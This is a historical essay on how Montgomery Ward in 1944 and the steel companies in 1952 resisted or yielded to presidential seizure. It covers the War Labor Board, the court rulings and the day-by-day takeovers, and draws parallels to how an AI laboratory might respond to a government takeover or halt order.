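# How Montgomery Ward (1944) and the steel companies (1952) resisted government seizure, and what their cases imply for an AI laboratory

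## What a government seizure is, and the two disputes in outline

In a government seizure, the state takes possession of a private business and runs it temporarily, while the company keeps ownership. American presidents have seized businesses mostly in wartime, and mostly to end labour disputes. In April 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt seized the Chicago headquarters of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and retail company, and soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won in the Supreme Court. Both cases bear on what an AI laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models) could do if the government moved to take it over or ordered it to stop training.

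### Seizure, nationalization, compulsory contracts and halt orders

A government seizure may change little on the surface. In his order of 8 April 1952, which FindLaw reproduces with the Supreme Court's decision, Truman told his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the steel mills and operate them. Unless Sawyer decided otherwise, the existing managers kept their jobs and went on collecting and paying out money in their companies' names. The companies' debts and contracts stayed in force, and shareholders could still receive dividends. Sawyer gained the power to set wages and working conditions. He had to return each plant once he judged that national defence no longer required him to hold it and that it would keep running effectively.

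Nationalization, by contrast, is permanent, and the state becomes the owner. Justice William O. Douglas, one of the six justices who ruled against Truman, thought that a temporary seizure falls short of nationalization but is still "a taking in the constitutional sense". He therefore thought the government had to pay just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property for public use.

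A compulsory contract leaves a company in possession of its business but requires it to accept a government order, usually ahead of other customers' orders. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president this kind of power. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, open its technology to unrestricted military use, and defence officials warned that they might invoke the Act if it refused. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), some experts thought such a use would be unprecedented. One of them, the attorney Joel Dodge, said that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

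From 1916 onwards, Congress passed several statutes that let the president seize a plant if its owner refused to give a government order priority. In September 1918 the War Department seized the plants of two manufacturers, Federal Enameling & Stamping in Pennsylvania and Mosler Safe in Ohio, because they had failed to fill compulsory orders.

With a halt order, the government tells a company to stop an activity but does not take over the business. Roosevelt and Truman had nearly the opposite aim, since they seized companies to keep goods moving. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed such a power for AI. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm".

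Some restrictions fit none of these descriptions. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers after the government placed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). DiMolfetta wrote in the Defense One edition that officials had ordered the company to limit foreign access. Nobody took possession of anything, and limiting access to a finished model differs from stopping the training of a new one.

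### Why wartime governments seized plants

The wartime seizures grew out of a bargain between industry, labour and the government. On 17 December 1941, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt convened twelve representatives of employers and twelve of workers. They agreed unanimously that there should be no strikes or lockouts during the war, that all labour disputes should be settled peacefully, and that a new board should handle them. Judge Evans (1945) recounted this history in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, when Ward's dispute reached the federal court of appeals in Chicago. Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board on 12 January 1942, with four members each for the public, employers and employees.

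The Board also had to hold down wages, which it did with a ceiling known as the Little Steel formula. The army was drawing millions of people out of the labour market, and without a ceiling, employers competing for the remaining workers would have bid up pay, and prices with it. Government officials told the court that the ceiling had held because unions had promised not to strike and employers had promised to abide by the Board's rulings. An employer who defied the Board therefore gave unions elsewhere less reason to keep their promise.

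Yet the Board could not enforce its directives itself. *Presidential Theory of the Commander-in-Chiefship in World War II* describes a court ruling that the directives rested on a moral obligation and that judges could neither enforce nor review them. Congress strengthened the system with the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith-Connally Act, which became law on 25 June 1943 over Roosevelt's veto. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* traces the act to a strike by nearly 500,000 coal miners that spring.

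The Act gave the Board power to summon witnesses and the president power to seize certain plants when a labour dispute interrupted production and threatened the war effort. Justice Felix Frankfurter stressed in 1952 that Congress had kept these powers separate. The Board had only administrative sanctions, and the president needed to seize a plant only when the Board reported that it had failed. While the government held a plant, it had to keep the existing terms of employment unless the Board approved a change, and return the plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency.

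Evans noted that between January 1942 and 27 October 1944 the Board and its branches handled about 362,000 cases, of which the Board sent only 31 to the president, or roughly one in 11,700. That ratio somewhat overstates how obedient employers and unions were, because the total includes voluntary wage cases as well as disputes.

Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, report that the government seized more than four dozen companies in labour disputes during the Second World War. The list that Frankfurter attached to his 1952 opinion, which Justia publishes, similarly has about fifty entries between June 1941 and Japan's surrender. The total exceeds 31 partly because it covers a longer period and partly because some seizures, such as those of the railways, followed other procedures. The government held some machine shops in Toledo, Ohio, for two days and a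 small Midwestern railway for three and a half years.

Many of these seizures ended a strike, but in others the employer seems to have been the one refusing. Frankfurter recorded no stoppage at S. A. Woods Machine in Boston or at Hughes Tool in Houston, but in both places the government introduced maintenance of membership, a contract rule that union members must remain members until the contract ends. His list is imperfect on this point, since he also recorded no stoppage at Ward's in April 1944, when thousands of its employees had just been on strike.

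The government kept seizing businesses after the fighting ended. Truman seized 28 industrial properties in labour disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, by the Independent Institute's count, and the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* describes such takeovers as "broadly tolerated" in the first half of the century. The wartime power to seize plants lapsed at the end of 1946. In the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, Congress instead let the president seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, that would delay a strike for up to 80 days. The Wage Stabilization Board, which dealt with the 1952 steel dispute, could only recommend terms. Truman had no seizure statute that fitted the case and claimed inherent power, meaning authority drawn from the Constitution.

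### The companies

Montgomery Ward was an odd target for a law about war production because it was mainly a retailer, and its three factories made less than 2 per cent of what it sold. It sold clothing, furniture, drugs, hardware, car parts and farm machinery from a catalogue of 130,000 items. In the year to 31 January 1944 its net sales were $595,932,821. It had more than 600 shops, over 30 million customers and 70,000 employees, though Waxman and Weitzman give a workforce of 78,000, spread over 47 states.

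The government based its case for Ward's importance on distribution. Ward's handled two-fifths of the country's mail-order trade and sold farmers a fifth of all the manufactured goods they bought. It had also filed 35,466 applications for priority in obtaining scarce articles, stating that it needed them for the war effort. These statements made it awkward for the company to argue later that its business had little to do with the war.

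In the steel case the government faced most of an industry. The companies that went to court included United States Steel, Bethlehem, Republic, Jones & Laughlin, Armco and Youngstown Sheet & Tube, which gave the case its name. Their employees belonged to a single union, the United Steelworkers of America, so one strike could close mills across the country. According to Annenberg Classroom's *A Decision to Limit Presidential Power*, the companies' profits in 1951 were their largest in more than thirty years.

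Solicitor General Perlman's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952), a request that the Supreme Court take the case, summarizes sworn statements that show most clearly the harm a steel stoppage would have done. Shipyards had enough steel to finish only 21 of the 98 ships under construction. One official estimated that a week without steel would delay production of engines and turbines by as much as a month. These figures came from the government's side of the lawsuit, but according to the petition, the companies did not contest them.

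### The two disputes, step by step

The Ward's dispute lasted more than three years and produced several seizures. The dates below come from Evans, Waxman and Weitzman, and Frankfurter's list.

| Date | Montgomery Ward |
|---|---|
| 19 February 1942 | A union, Local 20, becomes the bargaining agent for some of Ward's Chicago employees. |
| June 1942 | The Secretary of Labor refers a dispute over union security, seniority and the arbitration of grievances to the War Labor Board. |
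| 8 December 1942 | Ward's signs a one-year contract, after Roosevelt has personally ordered it to comply with the Board. |
| December 1943 | The contract expires. Ward's declines to renew it and later refuses the Board's order for a temporary extension. |
| 12 April 1944 | The Chicago union goes on strike. |
| 25 April 1944 | Roosevelt orders the seizure of the Chicago properties. |
| 27 April 1944 | Soldiers remove Avery from his office. |
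| 9 May 1944 | The government returns the Chicago properties. |
| 21 May 1944 | The government seizes Ward's Hummer factory in Springfield, Illinois, and holds it until 2 July 1945. |
| 27 December 1944 | After a strike in Detroit, the government seizes Ward's operations in nine cities, Chicago among them. |
| 1945 | A district court rules for Ward's, and the court of appeals then rules for the government. |
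| 18 October 1945 | The government returns the remaining properties at 11:59 p.m. |
| 5 November 1945 | The Supreme Court sets aside the appeal ruling and orders the lower court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing is left for a court to decide. |

Judge Evans put the number of strikers in Chicago at 5,500, while the ABA Journal reports that 12,000 union members were on strike. His figure is probably better, because he was working from sworn statements by both sides.

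The steel dispute took seven months from the union's first notice to the return of the mills, which the government held for only the last eight weeks. Most of the dates come from the government's petition and the Supreme Court's opinion.

| Date | The steel companies |
|---|---|
| 1 November 1951 | The union gives notice that it wants new wages and working conditions when its contract expires on 31 December. |
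| 22 December 1951 | Truman refers the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postpones its strike. |
| 10 January to 16 February 1952 | A panel of the Board holds public hearings in Washington and New York. |
| 20 March 1952 | The Board recommends terms. The union accepts them and the companies reject them. |
| 4 April 1952 | The union calls a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. |
| 8 April 1952 | Truman orders the seizure a few hours before the deadline, and the union calls off the strike. |
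| 9 and 21 April 1952 | Truman reports to Congress, which takes no action. |
| 30 April 1952 | A district court forbids Sawyer to keep the mills. The court of appeals grants a stay, suspending that ruling, on the same day. |
| 12 May 1952 | The Supreme Court hears argument. |
| 2 June 1952 | The Court rules against Truman by six votes to three, and he promptly returns the mills. |
| After the ruling | The steelworkers strike for 53 days before the union and the companies settle. |

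### The choices a company faces

A company facing seizure has to decide, before any official arrives, whether to accept the government's terms or refuse them. Ward's accepted them in 1942, after the president himself ordered it to, but refused in 1944, arguing that the union no longer represented a majority. The steel companies refused a nonbinding recommendation.

If the president then orders a seizure, the managers can yield under protest or make the government remove them. They must also decide whether to help the government run the business. In 1952 Sawyer made each steel company's president its operating manager, responsible for running it on the government's behalf. Avery didn't help, and kept directing much of his company by telephone. This choice hardly arises under a halt order, because the managers remain in charge of everything except the activity they have to stop.

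The company can sue or wait for the government to sue. The steel companies sued Sawyer, but in the Ward's case the government sued, asking the judges to declare its seizure lawful and to forbid interference with it. A company can also appeal to Congress and the public at any stage, even while it is still arguing over the terms.

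## Refusing the government's labour terms before the seizure

Montgomery Ward refused the War Labor Board's terms in 1942 and again in 1944, but only the second refusal led to a seizure. The steel companies had defied no order when Truman took their mills, because the Wage Stabilization Board had only made recommendations. In both disputes, refusal became dangerous to the companies once their workers went on strike or set a strike date.

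### Ward's gives way in 1942

Montgomery Ward accepted part of what the War Labor Board proposed in 1942. According to Judge Evans of the Seventh Circuit, it voluntarily complied with a directive on wages. It rejected a second directive, on union security, seniority and the arbitration of grievances. Avery particularly disliked maintenance of membership, even though workers had 15 days to leave the union before the rule bound them. The Board thought unions had earned this rule by giving up strikes, but Avery considered it a disguised closed shop (a workplace that employs only union members). He also did not see why a deal between the Board and the unions should count as law.

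In November 1942, TIME reported the company's two reasons for rejecting the directive, which covered 6,800 employees. Ward's argued that Congress had never given the Board the powers it was using, and that the Board members who supposedly represented industry and the public had abandoned those interests. The first argument had some merit, because Congress did not recognize the Board in a statute until June 1943.

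Wayne Morse, who represented the public on the Board, had already warned Ward's at a hearing that the country would do better to go through the war without the company than to lose the no-strike agreement. He said the Board would have to meet defiance with whatever government force was needed. Avery promised that Ward's would "respectfully obey" if the president himself told it to accept the Board's rulings. Roosevelt did so, and TIME later reported that he had to do it twice. Ward's then signed the one-year contract, though Waxman and Weitzman note that Avery yielded under protest.

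### The refusal of 1944

Ward's refused to renew the contract in December 1943, claiming that the union had lost its majority. The Board ordered a one-month extension while it checked the claim, and Ward's refused that too. Roosevelt (1944) said in *Excerpts from the Press Conference* that the Board's votes in the case were unanimous, so even the members who represented employers had voted against the company.

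The Board did little about the refusal at first. The union, by then as annoyed with the Board as with Ward's, went on strike on 12 April 1944. Evans's figure of 5,500 strikers may be too high, since TIME reported that 5,500 employees were eligible for the union and that the union claimed 4,500 of them had walked out.

The Board then referred the case to the president. On 23 April Roosevelt telegraphed Avery and the union that the employees would vote within thirty days on whether they wanted the union. Until then, he asked the company to keep to the terms of the old contract and the strikers to go back to work. The union complied but complained that the election was too soon. Ward's refused on 25 April, and Roosevelt ordered the seizure the same day. Avery had obeyed a presidential order in 1942, but this time a Ward's official asked, "What power has the President over a retail store?"

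Doubt about the union's majority cannot have been Ward's only reason for refusing to sign, and was probably not the main one. The doubt was not unreasonable, because almost two years had passed since the union won its election at Ward's, by about three to one according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. But the union won again on 9 May 1944, with what Evans called a substantial majority, and Ward's still did not sign. It now objected to the terms on arbitration, seniority and union security, the same subjects it had fought over in 1942.

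In *Executive Order 9438* (1944), Roosevelt blamed the trouble on the company's failure to comply with the Board's directives. He told the Secretary of Commerce to run the Chicago properties under two of those directives, dated 15 January and 5 April 1944, so the seizure put into effect the terms that Ward's had refused.

Ward's went on refusing elsewhere. In the seizure order reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt attributed the dispute at the Hummer factory to Ward's rejection of a directive of 14 April. In Portland, Oregon, a regional board set a minimum wage of 49 cents an hour. Ward's appealed and lost, failed to appear at a hearing in December 1944, and let a final deadline of 18 December pass. It had also refused wage directives for Detroit and Denver since August 1943. When Roosevelt seized the properties in nine cities, he ordered Ward's to obey two directives.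 TIME reported that one required back pay for 17 per cent of its 70,000 employees and the other required a contract with maintenance of membership.

The Denver refusal had gone unpunished for sixteen months. Roosevelt acted only after workers at four Detroit-area stores went on strike and others were threatening to follow. The War Labor Disputes Act allowed a seizure only after an interruption of work, so a company could ignore the Board for a long time if its employees kept working.

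### The argument that the Board's orders were only advisory

In the government's suit over the second seizure, Ward's claimed that it had broken no law, because the Board could only give advice, and complained that Roosevelt had seized its property to enforce recommendations. Judge Sullivan recorded these arguments in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the Northern District of Illinois trial ruling that came before Evans's.

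By then Ward's had already sued the Board in Washington to annul one of its directives. Judge Goldsborough of the District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the Board's motion to dismiss in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. National War Labor Board* (1944) on 20 March 1944, three weeks before the Chicago strike. He apparently let the suit go ahead, since it was the Board that appealed. In a second ruling that June, he indicated that during the national emergency he would not grant a preliminary injunction restraining the Board while the case continued.

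The company lost on appeal in *National War Labor Board v. Montgomery Ward*. *May Department Stores Co. v. Brown* (W.D. Mo. 1945), which summarizes the decision together with two similar cases, reports that the appeal judges held the Board's directives to be advisory and unenforceable, so courts could not review them. In November 1944 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's case.

Judge Edgerton, who wrote the Ward's opinion, explained the reasoning at length in the D.C. Circuit's *Employers Group of Motor Freight Carriers, Inc. v. National War Labor Board* (1944). About 300 New England trucking companies had sued to escape a wage directive. No statute allowed courts to review the Board, so the truckers had to rely on general principles. Edgerton found that earlier courts had stepped in without a statute when an official had directly harmed a legally protected interest, for example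 by withholding someone's land or mail, or when the official's action could become the basis for a prosecution or lawsuit. The directive met neither condition, because the truckers could keep paying their old wages without penalty.

The truckers replied that they obviously had to comply, since the president might otherwise seize their businesses. Edgerton called this speculative. He also held that the president's power to take property for the war did not depend on the Board, whose reports to the president would be "at most, advisory". He said judges could not stop the Board from giving the president bad advice, just as they could not stop the Attorney General from doing so. He noted that the government had seized some companies that defied the Board and others about which the Board had made no order.

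While debating the War Labor Disputes Act, Congress rejected an amendment by Senator Taft that would have let the Attorney General sue to enforce the Board's orders. It also dropped a provision that would have let courts review the orders on questions of law. The Board's chairman had opposed both enforcement and review, and Senator Connally, who co-wrote the Act, explained that Congress did not want to invite appeals and delays.

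So Ward's could not get a court to annul the orders because, as it had rightly argued, they were only advisory. The same problem arose with a milder punishment. In August 1943 Roosevelt had authorized an official to withdraw priorities and government contracts from companies that defied the Board. When United States Gypsum complained that officials were about to withhold its priorities, the D.C. Circuit (1944) cited its Ward's ruling and dismissed this as a prediction with no legal effect. An employer who wanted a judge to examine the government's demands had to wait until officials carried out the threat.

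Roosevelt was less lenient about the company's freedom to refuse. He told reporters in May 1944 that Montgomery Ward had a right to say no but had exposed itself to what followed. He compared the company to a citizen who refuses to go to jail but whom the police may take there anyway. The comparison is poor if the War Labor Board could only give advice, because a person sentenced to jail is legally required to go.

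### The argument that a retailer was not war business

The Board had authority only over disputes that might lead to "substantial interference with the war effort". Waxman and Weitzman report that the company's lawyers said its main business had nothing to do with the war, so the Board had no authority over it. The lawyers also argued that the seizure statute did not cover a retailer, a separate question that the courts took up later.

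This was hard to believe, because the company had filed 35,466 applications for scarce goods, several of which Evans quoted. Ward's had asked for car supplies for sixty farm supply shops in California, Nevada and Arizona, which it described as "serving the vital war manufacturing centers" as well as farmers. It said that war industries needed paint brushes and that men in nearby defence plants wanted tools. It also asked for milk and bath thermometers, saying that infants needed them and that many families could not buy them any other way.

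These statements are weak evidence of how much the war depended on Ward's. Anyone applying for scarce goods had a reason to mention the war, and a bath thermometer has little military use. But Ward's had used the statements to request special treatment and had often received it. Attorney General Francis Biddle pointed to the company's priority ratings in the legal opinion he gave Roosevelt before the first seizure. Evans found it "hardly consistent" for the company to make such claims and then deny that it was engaged in production. An AI laboratory that had won contracts or scarce computer chips by stressing its value to national security could face the same objection.

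The government also had a reason to act that did not depend on what Ward's sold. The Board's chairman said under oath that the wartime system of settling labour disputes could not survive "successful repudiation" by a company of that size. Roosevelt gave a similar reason in his statement on the December seizure, which the American Presidency Project reproduces.

### Wages and prices in the steel dispute

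The steel companies had to agree wages with the union, but they wanted the government to let them charge more for steel in return. Truman said in a December 1951 statement that the Wage Stabilization Board would consider the workers' claims, and the Office of Price Stabilization would decide whether the companies could raise prices to cover the cost.

In his broadcast of 8 April 1952, Truman listed the wage board's recommendations. Workers would get an average of 13¼ cents more an hour in 1952, and another 2½ cents from January 1953 if the union accepted an 18-month contract. Paid holidays and Sunday pay would also improve. According to an editors' note to Truman's letter to the board (1951), the board also recommended a modified union shop, a version of the rule that all employees must join the union. The companies opposed both the cost and compulsory membership.

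Estimates of the whole package were higher than Truman's wage figures. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* gives 26 cents an hour, and the companies said 30. The difference probably comes from the holidays, Sunday pay and other benefits.

Truman and the steel companies disagreed even about what the companies were asking for. Truman said they wanted to charge $12 more per ton, which he called "about the most outrageous thing I ever heard of". The companies denied having asked for any such increase. They said that the wage board's terms would eventually cost them $12 a ton, and that they had asked only for fair treatment on prices. They estimated that direct labour costs would rise by $6 a ton, so the other $6 must have been indirect costs. Truman put the cost of the board's terms at $4 or $5 a ton.

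Against this, the government offered a price rise of close to $3 a ton. The figure seems accurate, since TIME later reported that one producer, Weirton Steel, was entitled to $2.84. The offer was hardly a concession, because the Capehart amendment to the price-control law already required the government to allow the rise, whether or not wages went up. The gap between the offered rise and the direct cost of the wage terms was only $1 or $2 a ton on Truman's figures, and about $3 on the companies'.

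Truman argued that the companies could easily pay the difference. They were making $19.50 on each ton, and he calculated that they would still make $17 or $18 after paying for the whole package and collecting the Capehart increase. In the three years before the Korean War they had averaged a little over $11. But he was arguing his own side, and he did not say whether these profits were before or after tax.

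Truman also worried about other industries. Price officials had turned down makers of paper, brass, trucks and car parts, and he did not see how they could keep refusing others if they gave in to the steel companies. The ABA Journal reports that talks stalled when the Office of Price Stabilization cut back the companies' demands.

Meanwhile the union kept postponing the strike it had threatened for 31 December. By 8 April it had waited 99 days, 19 more than a Taft-Hartley injunction could have required. The delay made it hard for the companies to blame the union for the crisis. The union had also settled for less than it wanted, so Truman could present the companies as the only obstacle.

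### What each choice cost

Ward's complied under protest in 1942 and spent a year under a contract it disliked. It kept control of its business and was free to refuse again when the contract ended. But it got no ruling on the Board's powers, and its legal position worsened because Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act before the contract expired.

The steel companies lost little money by bargaining for five months, because they were still paying wages last raised in December 1950. The harm to them was mostly political. By tying wages to the price of steel, they let Truman tell the country that they were willing to stop production for profit. They also failed to get a larger price increase than the one they were already due by law. Still, they had rejected a recommendation rather than disobeyed an order, so they could go to court without a record of defiance like Avery's.

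Refusing until the government used force was the most damaging choice. Ward's lost possession of its Chicago properties for two weeks, the Hummer factory for more than thirteen months, and its operations in nine cities for almost ten months. It did avoid signing the contract, and Chicago still had no new agreement when Evans wrote in 1945. The refusal also led a court to examine whether the president could seize a retailer, after the judges in Washington had declined to review the Board's directives. But Ward's could not choose when this would happen, because the timing depended largely on when its employees went on strike.

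## The day of the takeover: being removed by force or yielding under protest

On 26 April 1944, Sewell Avery protested, put on his coat and walked out of his office. The next morning he came back and refused either to leave or to help the officials who had taken over, so soldiers carried him out. When the army returned in December, its general let Avery stay at his desk. In 1952 Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer left the steel companies' presidents in place. He sent them a telegram telling them to keep running their mills for the government, and they did so under protest.

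### The first attempts, 26 April 1944

Roosevelt's order of 25 April authorized the Secretary of Commerce, Jesse Jones, to take Ward's mail-order house, retail store and Schwinn warehouse in Chicago, and any property used to run them. Jones could also exercise the company's contractual rights. The Secretary of War had to provide army support only if Jones asked for it.

The War Secretary, Henry Stimson, objected even to that. Waxman and Weitzman quote the 1962 memoir of Attorney General Francis Biddle, in which Stimson pleads with Roosevelt that the army "must not be sent to act as clerks to sell women's panties". Biddle recalled the remark eighteen years later and had himself ordered the soldiers to act, so the wording may not be exact. Stimson also said that the war effort needed every man, but the Chicago operation took only a few dozen, so he was probably more worried about the kind of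 work than the number of soldiers.

Jones's under secretary, Wayne Taylor, went to Chicago to take charge. *Chicago Mail Order Firm Seized by President's Order* (1944), which the Michigan Daily compiled from Associated Press reports, says that Taylor and a Justice Department official served Avery with a copy of the order at noon on 26 April. Avery, who had already telegraphed Roosevelt that a seizure would be unconstitutional, rebuffed them. *Ward Co. Head Forcibly Ejected By Army's Soldiers* (1944), an Associated Press report in the Henderson Daily Dispatch, reports two failed attempts that day before the soldiers came. A U.S. marshal and eight deputies also joined Taylor, probably for the second attempt.

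Shortly before 7 p.m., 32 military policemen arrived in three trucks. About 1,500 employees and onlookers had gathered in the street, some booing and others cheering. Most of the soldiers stayed outside while a lieutenant and three men went up to Avery's office. The lieutenant told Avery that the government had taken possession of the building. Avery repeated that it had no legal authority to do so, but when the officials assured him that business would go on as usual, he put on his coat and hat and left.

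Soldiers then patrolled the building, and officials put up notices bearing Jones's name announcing that Ward's Chicago properties were under federal control. A company spokesman, who asked not to be named, said the management did not recognize the seizure.

Waxman and Weitzman give a slightly different account of the day, putting Taylor's visit early on 26 April and the number of soldiers at almost four dozen. The newspapers are probably more reliable on the time because they reported the events the same day. Waxman and Weitzman also leave out Avery's departure that evening, which makes his behaviour look more consistent than it was. He held out for almost seven hours and then yielded under protest, much as the steel companies would in 1952.

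### Avery's removal, 27 April 1944

Biddle flew to Chicago to deal with Avery in person. On the morning of 27 April he was meeting Taylor in Avery's office when Avery came in and refused to leave his chair. The Charlotte News' *Thursday, April 27, 1944* (1944), which summarizes that day's front page, reports that Avery refused to hand over the company's books or tell employees to cooperate. Biddle ordered the soldiers to remove him, and two of them carried him out of the building.

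Sources quote Avery slightly differently. The American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) has him yelling "To hell with the government!" at Biddle, while Waxman and Weitzman give the words as "to hell with government". They also place the remark during the removal, whereas Lawyers, Guns & Money places it before Biddle gave his order, suggesting that it provoked the order. In both accounts, Avery then called Biddle a "New Dealer", a supporter of Roosevelt's economic programme, which was evidently the worst insult he could think of.

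Biddle told reporters that Avery had refused to cooperate with the officials in charge and could return when he was ready to do so. He said the government intended to keep possession of the business but wanted it to run without interruption, with the company's own staff taking part.

This suggests that Avery lost his office mainly because he would not help. The government already had the building, but it lacked the company's records and an instruction from the chairman that his staff should obey the new managers. The caption in the Wilmington Morning Star's *Troops Carry Avery From Ward Store* (1944) also gives his refusal to hand over the books as the reason. The Associated Press reported more broadly that he had refused to yield his offices even to the president's authority. He probably refused both, but he had shown the evening before that he would leave when soldiers told him the government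 was in possession.

Later retellings often make two mistakes, and QuizzClub's quiz page *Who is the man being removed from his office* makes both. It says that the National Guard carried Avery out, and its title dates the event to December 1944. On the day of the removal, the Associated Press described the men as soldiers from an army detail. The University of Oregon's online exhibit *Sewell Avery* also names the army, and dates the news photograph to 27 April. The December date is impossible, because Hubert Humphrey, later vice-president, spoke of Avery "being carried from his office by American soldiers" in a radio broadcast on 5 May, *Montgomery Ward Case* (1944). The mistake presumably comes from the second seizure, in December, when the army took over but did not carry anyone out.

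The Charlotte News reported that Avery was still sitting in his chair when the soldiers carried him. The caption in the Wilmington paper says only that two soldiers held him firmly. He may have been carried part of the way in the chair.

### General Byron takes the next office, December 1944

For the second seizure, Roosevelt put the army in charge from the start. In *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*, Roosevelt (1944) warned that the government would not tolerate "any interference with war production in this critical hour", but the officer he sent was much more polite.

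According to TIME, Major General Joseph Byron went to Avery's office on 28 December and handed him the president's order. Avery called it arbitrary, coercive and illegal. He also complained that Roosevelt had failed to act against James Petrillo, the head of the musicians' union. He said that if a president could seize some people's property and spare others, the country no longer had a government by law.

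Avery again refused to leave. General Byron left him at his desk and took the adjoining office. Byron and his staff used a pay telephone down the hall for a day while army technicians installed a switchboard, and they turned the company auditorium into an office for clerks and advisers.

Ward's officials, like Avery in April, refused to hand over the books, but this time army officers found the records themselves. Once the army could get the books without Avery's help, it had less reason to remove him, and he had lost his most useful means of obstruction.

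Avery told reporters that he was still running the company and would come to work every day "unless they throw me out bodily." But TIME reported that by the end of the week he had no work to do and spent his days talking to the company's lawyers and dodging photographers. Biddle, who remembered April painfully, called him "perfectly harmless" at a press conference and a few minutes later described him as a tough old man who would not back down.

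Byron had avoided one spectacular removal, but he still relied on the threat of others to get Ward's staff to work for him. The Bend Bulletin's *U.S. Takes Over More Properties Of Ward Firm* (1945) reported on 2 January that he would remove company personnel who did not cooperate. On the same day, the army took two more of Ward's warehouses in Detroit.

### Sawyer's telegram, 8 April 1952

Sawyer had to take over far more businesses than Jones or Byron, and had only a few hours before the strike deadline. A photograph described by the Truman Library (1952) shows him signing orders to 74 steel companies on 8 April. The orders stated that the companies' properties were in the government's possession from midnight.

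Sawyer then left the companies' own presidents to carry out the takeover. In a telegram to each of them, reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952), he appointed the president operating manager for the United States and called on him to serve "as a loyal and patriotic citizen". If the recipient was not the company's chief executive, the telegram applied to whoever was.

Sawyer gave each operating manager a short list of things to do:

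- Reply by wire, acknowledging the appointment.
- Fly the United States flag at all the premises.
- Post a notice that the government had taken possession.
- Set up books that kept the period of government operation separate.
- Tell employees about the arrangement.
- Otherwise produce and distribute steel as before.

The only visible changes were the flag, the notice and the separate account books. The books would also help either side work out later what had happened to the company's money under government control.

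Sawyer excluded from the seizure coal and metal mines, and railways whose employees came under a separate labour law. A company president could also recommend that the government release any property he thought had nothing to do with the dispute. In a formal order issued the same day, Sawyer said that the companies' managers, officers and employees were now serving the government. He forbade anyone to interfere with the government's operation of the plants, but named no penalty.

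Sawyer carefully limited the reply he drafted for the presidents to acknowledging that they had received the appointment: "I acknowledge receipt of appointment as Operating Manager on behalf of the United States". A president could send it without saying that the seizure was lawful or promising not to challenge it.

### How the steel companies answered

Justice Hugo Black wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the steel companies obeyed Sawyer's orders "under protest" and brought proceedings against him. They acted before seeing how he would use his powers. Walter Watson, a vice-president of Youngstown Sheet & Tube, swore a statement for the company's lawsuit on 8 April, before the seizure took effect at midnight. Lawyers for Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem appeared before a judge on 9 April.

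Youngstown also gave a reason for not resisting physically. It said in its complaint that the seizure threatened its directors, officers, agents and employees with criminal penalties for anything they did to resist. The company had reason to stress this danger, since it was trying to show how much the seizure harmed it. But the fear was understandable, because a manager who refused to let officials into a mill would have been betting that a court would later agree with him about the president's powers.

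E. J. Lavino & Company, a smaller firm in Philadelphia, argued that it should not have been on the list. It made ferromanganese, an alloy used in making steel, and heat-resistant materials for furnaces, but no steel. In *Affidavit* (Leith, 1952), Andrew Leith, a vice-president, said that Lavino had never taken part in the steel industry's national wage negotiations. At one of its plants, the president of the union local had posted a notice on 4 April telling workers that a steel strike would not involve them. Three days later Lavino received letters from the union's national president announcing a strike at all three of its plants.

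Lavino wrote to Sawyer on 10 April. Two days later Sawyer released all the company's properties except the three plants it most needed back. Lavino then sued. In a sworn reply, Sawyer said that the president had referred a dispute involving Lavino to the Wage Stabilization Board in December, which Leith denied. Sawyer also said that, after considering statements from the company and the union, he had concluded that strikes would follow if he returned the plants. A company could therefore obey the seizure and still bargain with Sawyer over which properties it covered, but he would not return a plant if he expected a strike to close it.

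### Advantages and costs for the company

Neither company had to use force to preserve its legal objections. Avery had stated his objections in a telegram to Roosevelt and repeated them to the lieutenant on 26 April, so being carried out the next day added little that a judge could use. By December he was saying that he most wanted a court test of the president's powers. He would have had one even if he had handed over the books, because the government itself asked a Chicago court to approve the seizure.

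The steel companies' obedience gave the government one argument against them. To get an injunction before a full trial, they had to show that the seizure was doing them harm that money could not repair. The government's lawyers replied that there was no such harm, partly because Sawyer had left the companies' managements in control, and that the companies could recover damages later. Black rejected the argument because the losses from seizing a working business would be difficult or even impossible to measure. Still, a company that yields should record the harm it expects as well as its protest, as Watson did on the first day.

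Watson said he worried mainly that government agents could now see Youngstown's trade secrets, which might reach its competitors, and that the agents had no particular reason to protect the company's relations with customers. An AI laboratory would have more to fear from such access, because anyone who copied its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could keep running the model after the company got its offices back.

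In their own *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, separate from the government's, the steel companies also warned that Sawyer could use their funds to pay for the wage board's terms, which would cost them several hundred million dollars a year. They argued that if the seizure turned out to be illegal, they could not recover this money from the government, and Sawyer could never repay it himself. Keeping their presidents in office did not protect the companies from this loss, because the presidents had to work under Sawyer's supervision, but it let the companies keep the mills running as usual and see what the government was doing while they waited for a ruling.

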